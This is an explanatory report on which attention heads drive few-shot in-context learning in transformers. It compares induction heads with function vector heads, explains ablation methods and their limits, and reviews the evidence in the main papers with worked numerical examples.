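# Induction heads and function vector heads: which drive few-shot in-context learning?

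## Attention heads, few-shot prompts and ablation: the background

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given a few worked examples and a new case, the model often completes the new case correctly. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. A model with seven billion parameters has about a thousand heads, and this report is about which of them make in-context learning work.

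Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attributed in-context learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and copy what followed it. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task. Across twelve models, few-shot accuracy depended more on the FV heads, especially in the larger models. However, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some candidate FV heads work against the correct answer, and Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a larger role for induction heads in models that reuse their layers.

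### A few-shot prompt

This prompt is adapted from an example in Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*:

> Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:

The correct continuation is "Cairo". The word "capital" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to infer the task from the two pairs. Experiments usually include more pairs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) put ten pairs in each prompt, drawn for this task from a list of 197 countries and their capitals. They measured accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first.

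### What an attention head reads and writes

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. "Egypt" might be one token and the colon after it another. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation, layer ℓ updates it like this:

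h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a₁(ℓ) + a₂(ℓ) + …

Here h is the residual stream at one position, m is the output of a multilayer perceptron (a block that processes each position separately), and a₁, a₂ and so on are the outputs of the layer's attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the example, the final position is the colon after "Egypt", so the model must predict "Cairo" from the vector at that position alone.

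A head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position, then takes a weighted average of those vectors over the current and earlier positions. It multiplies the average by its own output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights determine which positions information comes from, and the matrices determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. At the last colon, one head might put most of its weight on "Egypt" and move the country's identity there. Another might put weight on "Athens" and "Beijing" and move the information that the answers are capitals.

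An induction head that only copied literally would make the prediction worse here. The current token is a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons were "Athens" and "Beijing", so the head would raise the probability of two wrong capitals. Olsson and colleagues argued that the same heads also do looser, more abstract matching.

Researchers can study attention heads one at a time because a layer adds their outputs together. Standard code stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing. An experimenter can therefore change one head's term without changing the other heads in that layer. The outputs of heads in later layers may change, because those layers take the altered sum as input.

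Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was supposed to switch off single heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144. The code zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it did not isolate a single head. On a simple copying task, its estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

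### Two meanings of in-context learning

The prompt about Egypt illustrates few-shot in-context learning, which researchers measure by accuracy. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the same term has a second meaning, which starts from a different observation: tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its beginning. The measure here is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The token-loss difference compares two positions:

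token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

L₅₀ is the loss at the 50th token, averaged over many texts, and L₅₀₀ is the same for the 500th. If L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ is positive, the extra context helped. Olsson and colleagues subtracted L₅₀ from L₅₀₀ and called the result the "in-context learning score", so in their charts a more negative number is better. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and proposed the newer name to prevent confusion. As Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, the choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token text, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

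Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. The model then typically gives the right token a probability of about 5% at the 50th token and a little over 7% at the 500th.

Suppose further training makes this model better at repeating names. In a Harry Potter book, "the Dursleys" will probably have appeared well before the 500th token, so the model can easily lower its loss by copying the second half of the name. The loss at the 500th token drops to 2.4, and the difference rises to 0.6. Accuracy on the capitals task need not change, since the prompt doesn't contain "Cairo" for the model to copy. Conversely, a model might get much better at working out a task from a list of pairs, but ordinary documents contain few such lists, so its average loss at the 500th token would hardly change.

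Şahin and colleagues produced this split in a real model by training it without penalising its errors on tokens it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. The model's token-loss difference got worse over training, but its few-shot accuracy on tasks like the capitals one stayed close to that of a normally trained model. Nearly a third of the tokens in the training text were copyable in this way, which helps explain why the token-loss difference mostly tracks copying.

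The measure can also mislead because the difference grows when the early loss gets worse. A model with losses of 3.4 and 2.8 scores 0.6, the same as the improved copier above, although it predicts worse at both positions than the model we started with. Kapl and colleagues found something similar in a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice. Its loss fell more between early and late tokens than that of an ordinary model of the same depth, but was still higher at the end of the text.

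Olsson and colleagues sensibly preferred the loss-based measure because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it fails to isolate specific behaviours, but expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. That expectation matters because Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the biggest reason their conclusion differs from the earlier one.

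### Extractive and abstractive tasks

Few-shot tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. In an extractive task, the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list of animals or the person's name in a sentence. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a country's capital, an antonym or a French translation.

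There is some evidence that models handle abstractive and extractive tasks differently internally. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes an experiment that removed feed-forward blocks, another name for the multilayer perceptrons. Performance fell on an abstractive task, but the model maintained its performance on an extractive task even with a large proportion of the blocks removed. This fits the idea that abstractive answers come from what the model stored during training.

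Copying from the prompt can help with some tasks classed as abstractive. That experiment's abstractive task includes turning "silver" into "Silver", where the answer is in the prompt except for a capital letter. Todd and colleagues class sentiment classification as abstractive, but it has only two labels, so ten examples will nearly always include the right one, and a model can get some answers right by copying labels. Şahin and colleagues checked how much this matters by choosing examples that never shared the query's answer. Over 34 abstractive tasks, their normally trained model's average accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Copying labels is less of a concern in the capitals task, because each country has its own answer.

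### Removing heads

Researchers use ablation to find out whether a model uses a head. They disable the head and measure how much worse the model performs. A transformer has no "off" value for a head, so they have to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on a different prompt.

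*Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and the part specific to the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the prompt-specific part. For example, if a head pushes the model towards a capitalised word in the same way on every prompt, mean ablation leaves that effect in place.

The choice of prompts for the average matters a lot here. An average over capitals prompts alone would keep what those prompts have in common, which is the task. Replacing an FV head's output with that average could leave the model with the very information the experimenter meant to remove. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their whole task dataset.

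An ablation also needs a comparison, since removing almost any large set of heads does some damage. The usual control removes the same number of heads at random. A stricter control picks the random heads from the same layers as the heads under study, in case the effect depends on the layer. Huang used both. He used half of his copying examples to choose five heads in GPT-2 small and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

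Those controls showed that the five heads mattered, but not whether they mattered specifically for copying. Huang compared the damage on copying with the damage on addition problems, and the difference was not reliably larger than when ablating random heads. Accuracy could also miss damage on both tasks. GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right, so ablation could not lower its score. It scored 99.5% on copying, where ablating a head could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers.

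### Two limits of ablation

Zeroing a head can push a model into a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate "deletion", the loss of information that the component carried, from "spoofing", the confusion that the substitute value causes. They searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of the three constants carries information about the prompt, so the extra damage from zero and mean ablation is all spoofing. Mean ablation is the gentler of these two standard methods, but spoofing still causes most of its damage for the median component.

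The choice of substitute matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when used to remove the components identified as necessary for a prediction. When only those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resample ablation. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments are of the first kind, in which selected components are removed. They chose mean ablation to avoid unfamiliar states, and their findings also held under zero ablation.

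The other limit of ablation is that the rest of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late perceptron blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the score that answer had lost.

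Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads, though the repair was partial and varied widely between prompts. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3.

A large drop in accuracy after ablation, well beyond the random control, is decent evidence that the model was using the ablated heads. A negligible drop is harder to interpret, because the model may not have been using those heads or other heads may have compensated for their loss. Much of the case against induction heads rests on negligible drops.

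### The Pythia models

Many experiments on this question use Pythia, a suite of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released in 2023. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on public text in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training, so anyone can check when a given head developed its behavior.

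## The 2022 case for induction heads

The case began in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues analyzed a very small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons. They found that several heads in the second layer continued patterns that had already occurred in the text. The name "induction heads" comes from inductive reasoning, in this case the inference that if B followed A earlier, B will probably follow A again.

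### How the circuit works

In a text of the form A B … A, the model has to predict what follows the second A. For example, the name "Dursleys" in *Harry Potter* ends with the tokens "urs" (A) and "leys" (B). The model has read the name once and has now reached "urs" again.

A head sets its attention weights by comparing vectors. It computes a "query" from the residual stream at the current position and a "key" at each position it can read from, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. This causes a difficulty. The head needs to attend to "leys", but the key at "leys" would normally describe only "leys", which has nothing in common with "urs". Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

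1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "leys" it reads "urs" and adds a vector to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by 'urs'".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" computes a query that matches this mark. The key at "leys" now contains the mark, so "leys" gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head reads the identity of "leys" and adds a vector that raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

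A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier head to leave the mark. The circuit works for any A and B because it compares tokens instead of storing particular pairs. Elhage and colleagues checked this with random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. When a token has no earlier match, the heads attend to the start of the text and have almost no effect.

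Later work supports this account of the circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to label items from a list of item-label pairs. They could read the steps above directly from its weights. They then built a simplified version whose training depends on only 19 numbers, three of which grew. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. The circuit formed slightly faster when only these three could change.

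Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the account in another way, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The description above therefore accounts for nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on loss, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

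### The induction score

Reading a circuit from the weights is impractical in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the attended token's probability.

The induction score measures the first property. Yin and Steinhardt draw 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them in the same order. Written as an average, their score for a head is

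induction score = (1/50) × Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to 50

Here r′ᵢ is the i-th token of the second copy, and a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the head's attention weight from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁, the token that followed rᵢ in the first copy. They average the result over 1,000 random sequences.

Here is the calculation for an invented head on a sequence of only four tokens, "lamp seven fox blue lamp seven fox blue":

| Current token, second copy | Token that followed it before | Attention weight |
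|---|---|---|
| lamp | seven | 0.9 |
| seven | fox | 0.8 |
| fox | blue | 0.6 |
| blue | lamp (start of the second copy) | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.75. On the full 100-token sequence, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, so induction heads are easy to spot. *Induction Mosaic*, a chart on the researcher Neel Nanda's website, shows this kind of score for every head in about 40 open-source models.

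Because the score doesn't measure the second property, it can be high for the wrong heads. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its probability. By their definition these are not induction heads, yet they would get a high induction score. This is probably a minor problem in most models, since Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured both properties during training and found them highly correlated.

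### The hypothesis and the models

Olsson and colleagues asked whether the circuit matters beyond toy models, and hypothesised that induction heads might be behind "the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, so "majority" refers to that measure, not to few-shot accuracy. The hypothesis also assumed that induction heads can go beyond literal copying and complete a pattern when the earlier A and B are merely similar to the current ones.

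Later papers often drop these qualifications. Muşat and colleagues, for instance, credit the 2022 work with tracing most in-context learning to induction heads, but omit the "might" and the particular measure.

The researchers trained or collected 34 models, with one training run each. Most were small, with one to six layers, and came in versions with and without perceptrons. They saved 200 checkpoints for each of the main small models. They also studied six "full-scale" models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each. These were Anthropic's own models, and outsiders could not inspect them.

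The paper makes six arguments and grades each one by model size. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with perceptrons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
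| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| Some induction heads do abstract matching | No evidence | No evidence | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help, and could generalise | Weak, mechanistic | No evidence | No evidence |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not applicable | Not applicable | Analogy |
| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

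The evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, received an overall grade of "strong, causal" for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. The token-loss difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a bump, a short stretch where loss fell more steeply than before or after. Olsson and colleagues called this transition the phase change, and in the largest models it took place in the first 1–2% of training. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

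The change in individual predictions also looks like induction. Over the phase change, a model got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name occurs several times. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Over 75% of the final token-loss difference formed in this window, but induction heads didn't necessarily produce all of that. The researchers pointed out that something else might have caused both the difference and the induction heads to form. Perhaps models learn to combine heads in different layers at this point, which would allow induction heads and other useful circuits to form together. The full-scale models also had so few checkpoints that changes at different times could seem simultaneous.

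Other researchers have since confirmed that the heads form early, though the number of tokens varies. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of sequences per update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per sequence). This formula predicted when induction heads began to form:

tokens seen = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For 1,024-token sequences, the predicted value is about 46 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 410 million with a batch size of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer prevented induction heads from forming.

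Olsson and colleagues considered their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training, since the mechanism could later change while the token-loss difference stayed flat. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) gives some reason for this caution. In three models of the one-billion-parameter class, including Pythia 1B, induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training, but the set of induction heads kept changing. Of all the heads in the set either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times.

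### Changing when induction heads form

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. The key at "leys" can now include information about "urs" without a previous-token head.

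With smeared keys, a one-layer model showed the jump in in-context learning and a two-layer model showed it earlier than usual, as predicted if induction heads cause the jump.

Removing a head from a finished model shows whether the model needs it at that point, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains. It does not show that the ability developed because the head formed. This experiment tests that more directly than ablation does, by shifting when the heads form.

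However, smeared keys give every head easier access to the previous token, so they might also help other mechanisms that need it. The researchers tested smeared keys only in one- and two-layer models. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, but left open the possibility that larger models also have other mechanisms.

### Ablations in small models

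Olsson and colleagues considered ablation their strongest evidence. They removed heads one at a time from the small models, at checkpoints throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. Each time they measured the loss on 10,000 texts.

The ablation experiments ran the model twice. The first run was normal and recorded all the attention patterns. The second set one head's output to zero and forced the other heads to keep their recorded patterns. This separates the information a head passes on from its influence on where later heads attend. It also understates the importance of previous-token heads. An induction head normally relies on a previous-token head to attend to the right place, but here the recorded pattern keeps it attending there even after the previous-token head is removed.

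From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. Removing an induction head also tended to undo the phase change, moving the losses on individual tokens back towards their earlier values. One head in the six-layer model had a similar effect when removed even though it was not an induction head, and this exception was unexplained.

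Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger. The researchers attributed this to the damaged model being worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more for the context to contribute.

This is good causal evidence for attention-only models. When the attention patterns are fixed, such a model's next-token scores are essentially a sum of its heads' contributions, so setting one head to zero removes only that head's contribution. In models with perceptrons, the scores are no longer such a sum, so compensation and spoofing can both distort the measurements. The results in those models supported the same conclusion, but the researchers called them only suggestive. They did not test how ablation affects few-shot accuracy in any of the models.

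They did not ablate the full-scale models, partly because of the compute required. A larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute, so they estimate that the total grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model ten times as large would need about 21 times as much compute.

### The evidence for large models

Olsson and colleagues looked in large models for induction heads that do more than copy. They described three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, all of which scored at least 0.75 for attention on repeated random tokens. One mainly copied text. When the model was given a sentence in English and then in French or German, another head attended to the next word to translate. This head did not always raise the probability of the translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers do the remaining processing.

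The third head's behaviour is the closest to few-shot learning. The prompt contained lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, which is striking because it also copies random tokens. But the correct label was already in the prompt, as in an extractive task, and the researchers did not remove the head to test whether the model needed it.

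In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) clarify how such loose matching can happen. They found attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that perform literal induction in early layers and "fuzzy" induction in middle ones. One head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because both words have an "ee" sound, and then promotes a line break. A head of this kind could match "Egypt" with "Greece" in the capitals prompt, but because it copies literally, it would then promote "Athens" rather than "Cairo". Luger and colleagues also note that the induction score doesn't track fuzzy matching, since it counts only exact matches between tokens.

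The final argument was that large models resemble small ones. All the models with more than one layer went through the phase change, and their token-loss differences rose by similar amounts, ending at around 0.4 in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Olsson and colleagues found this strange and traced it to large models gaining most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins at the 50th.

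The resemblance supports a shared mechanism, but it also shows a weakness in the measure. A two-layer model is surely much worse than a 13-billion-parameter model at inferring tasks from a few examples, but the token-loss difference doesn't reflect this.

Researchers outside Anthropic had to use other models to check the findings at larger scale. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, searched the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. His comment, which Olsson and colleagues also published with their paper, shows that such heads are not unique to Anthropic's models, but it doesn't address how much of in-context learning they account for.

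Olsson and colleagues found one alternative most compelling: other kinds of heads also form during the phase change and, like induction heads, build on the output of earlier heads. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so above a certain size the other heads might together contribute more than induction heads do. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no ablations in the large models.

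## How function vector heads were found

Olsson and colleagues started from a known type of head and asked how much it contributes to in-context learning. Todd and colleagues instead took few-shot tasks that a model can already do and searched all its heads for the ones that carry information about the task.

Todd and colleagues first worked with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They averaged its residual stream at the final position over many antonym prompts, then added this average back while the model processed a single word with no examples. At layer 12, this made the model give the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore held some information about the task, mixed with everything else in the stream at that point. To find where the information came from, they looked at the attention heads, since only heads can move it from the examples to the final position.

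### Scoring each head

Their procedure has four steps. For the capitals task, it works like this:

1. The researchers run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct country-capital pairs and a new country. They use only prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head, they average its output at the final position over these prompts.
2. In other prompts they shuffle the capitals, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The examples no longer show how a country and its answer are related.
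3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt but replace one head's output at the final position with that head's average from step 1.
4. They record how much the probability of the correct answer, "Cairo", goes up or down.

They repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head, prompt and task. The FV score of a head is its average gain:

FV score = mean over tasks t of { mean over shuffled prompts q of [ P(y | q, a := ā(t)) − P(y | q) ] }

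Here a is the head's output, ā(t) is its average on task t, y is the correct answer to prompt q, and ":=" marks the replacement. Todd and colleagues called this quantity the average indirect effect.

Here is the calculation for one head, with invented numbers, two tasks and two shuffled prompts per task:

| Task | Query and answer | Probability before | Probability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
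| Capitals | Egypt, Cairo | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Capitals | Peru, Lima | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Antonyms | hot, cold | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Antonyms | early, late | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The average gain is 0.06 on capitals and 0.02 on antonyms, so the FV score is 0.04.

Even the best heads in real models have low scores. Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts per task and, for GPT-J, 18 abstractive tasks. The best of GPT-J's 448 heads scored about 0.053, compared with about 0.047 for the best head in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and about 0.037 in the 70-billion one. Most heads score near zero. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a distribution that peaks at zero and has a long tail of a few higher scores.

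A shuffled prompt still shows the model what type of answer to give. If the task is to name capitals, for example, all the answers in the prompt are still capital cities. Across six tasks, GPT-J got 39.1% of shuffled prompts right, compared with 5.5% when it had no examples. Because the shuffled examples already show the type of answer, a head that only signals that type has less room to score well.

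GPT-J's ten highest-scoring heads were mostly in its early-middle layers, and at the final position they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads would do the same, so Todd and colleagues also measured the heads' induction scores. Three of the ten had fairly high scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). The other seven attended to the answers in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens. The two types of head therefore overlap, but most of the top FV heads in this model were not induction heads.

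### From heads to a function vector

To build a function vector for a task, Todd and colleagues added up the top heads' averages on that task:

v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + āₖ(t)

The researchers used the same heads for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ by task. They used 10 heads for GPT-J because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. They used 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B. In each case, this is about 2–3% of the model's heads.

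They then gave the model a query with no examples, such as "Egypt:", and added the vector to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through the layers. They also tried this on prompts with shuffled examples. These are the average accuracies on six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals):

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
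|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores. Including the other queries made little difference. Accuracy depended heavily on selecting heads. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised accuracy on prompts without examples to only 9.5%.

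Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Given the vector but no examples, GPT-J got 83.2% of capitals right but only 19.7% of past tenses. On 34 further tasks, some of them extractive, average accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vector had little effect on a few tasks in GPT-J, including synonyms and sentiment classification.

Todd and colleagues had extracted the vectors from prompts in a fixed question-and-answer format, so they tested whether the vectors also worked in other formats. Across 20 other formats, GPT-J's accuracy without examples averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. They also tried ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the end of the sentence and at each token the model then generated. After "If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit", GPT-J named the capital within ten tokens 23.2% of the time on its own and 70.4% of the time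 with the capitals vector. With the antonym vector, it continued "The word 'limitless', means" with "finite". Over many words, the vector raised the share of antonyms produced after this sentence from 1.5% to 55.2%. Other combinations of task and sentence worked less well. For example, with the past-tense vector, the model gave the past tense after "When I think of [verb], I usually" 16.1% of the time.

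### What the vector carries

The function vector for capitals made the model favour answers that fit the query, rather than just making capitals in general more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector directly into token probabilities, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. But when they added it to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, while that of "London" rose by only 1.3.

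Substitute vectors built to favour the same top 100 words as the original function vectors were less accurate in GPT-J. On the capitals task, the substitute reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. On antonyms, it reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Favouring likely answer words therefore explains some of the original vector's effect on capitals but very little of its effect on antonyms.

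Simple arithmetic on word vectors can't explain the antonym result either. If adding v turned the vector for "big" into the vector for "small", and adding it again turned "small" back into "big", then 2v would be zero. More likely, the vector specifies the task, and later layers compute the answer. This is consistent with the finding that adding the vector in about the last third of the layers, where little computation remains, has almost no effect.

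A small model may be able to build such a vector but not use it fully. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, made a similar vector for GPT-2 small. They took each head's average output on the task and subtracted the output predicted from the model's typical attention on ordinary text. With the vector for the capitals task, the model named a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

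Function vectors can sometimes be combined. To make a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country, added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the combined vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from the task and 32% for a prompt with ten ordinary examples. In Llama 2 13B, however, the combined vector reached only 37%, compared with 73% for the direct one. The same method also largely failed in GPT-J for antonyms and French translations.

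### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. The two preprints came out on the same day, according to Todd and colleagues' project page.

Hendel and colleagues took the whole residual stream at one layer instead of selecting heads. To get a vector for the capitals task, they would give the model several country-capital pairs and a dummy query, such as "Peru →", then save the stream at the last arrow. Next, they would run the model on "Egypt →" with no examples and replace the stream at the arrow in the same layer with the saved vector. In later layers, the model has only the vector and the word "Egypt" to work with. They used a dummy query because a vector saved from the Egypt query itself could contain information about Egypt, perhaps even the answer.

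"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the best layer for each model. The task vector preserved around 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while models given neither examples nor a vector reached only 10–20% accuracy. On naming countries' capitals, GPT-J scored 80% with examples, 72% with the vector and 19% with neither. Accuracy fell more on some tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation, where Pythia 2.8B scored 76% with examples and 26% with the vector.

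The whole stream worked much better here than it did for Todd and colleagues, who got only 9.5% from it. Todd and colleagues added an average over many prompts to the existing stream, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream with a vector from one set of examples. The tasks and layers also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues tested whether the model relies on this vector when it can also read the examples. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairings, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The model apparently made little use of the examples from the layer where the researchers inserted the vector onward.

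This is good evidence that models compress the examples into a summary of the task, but it doesn't identify which heads write the summary, because the residual stream combines the outputs of every earlier head and perceptron. The FV score ranks individual heads, so they can be compared with induction heads.

### How separate examples contribute

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides what any single example adds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead computed a vector for each prompt by summing the FV heads' outputs at the prompt's final position. They studied six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

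To isolate one example, they let the final position attend only to that example and the query. This gave them a separate vector for each of the n examples, v₁ to vₙ. They then tried to reconstruct the vector for the full prompt, v, as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each weight is tied to a position in the prompt, such as the second example, and is the same for all prompts in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The reconstruction accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. Adding it to prompts without examples also recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vector gives. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already conjectured that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples.

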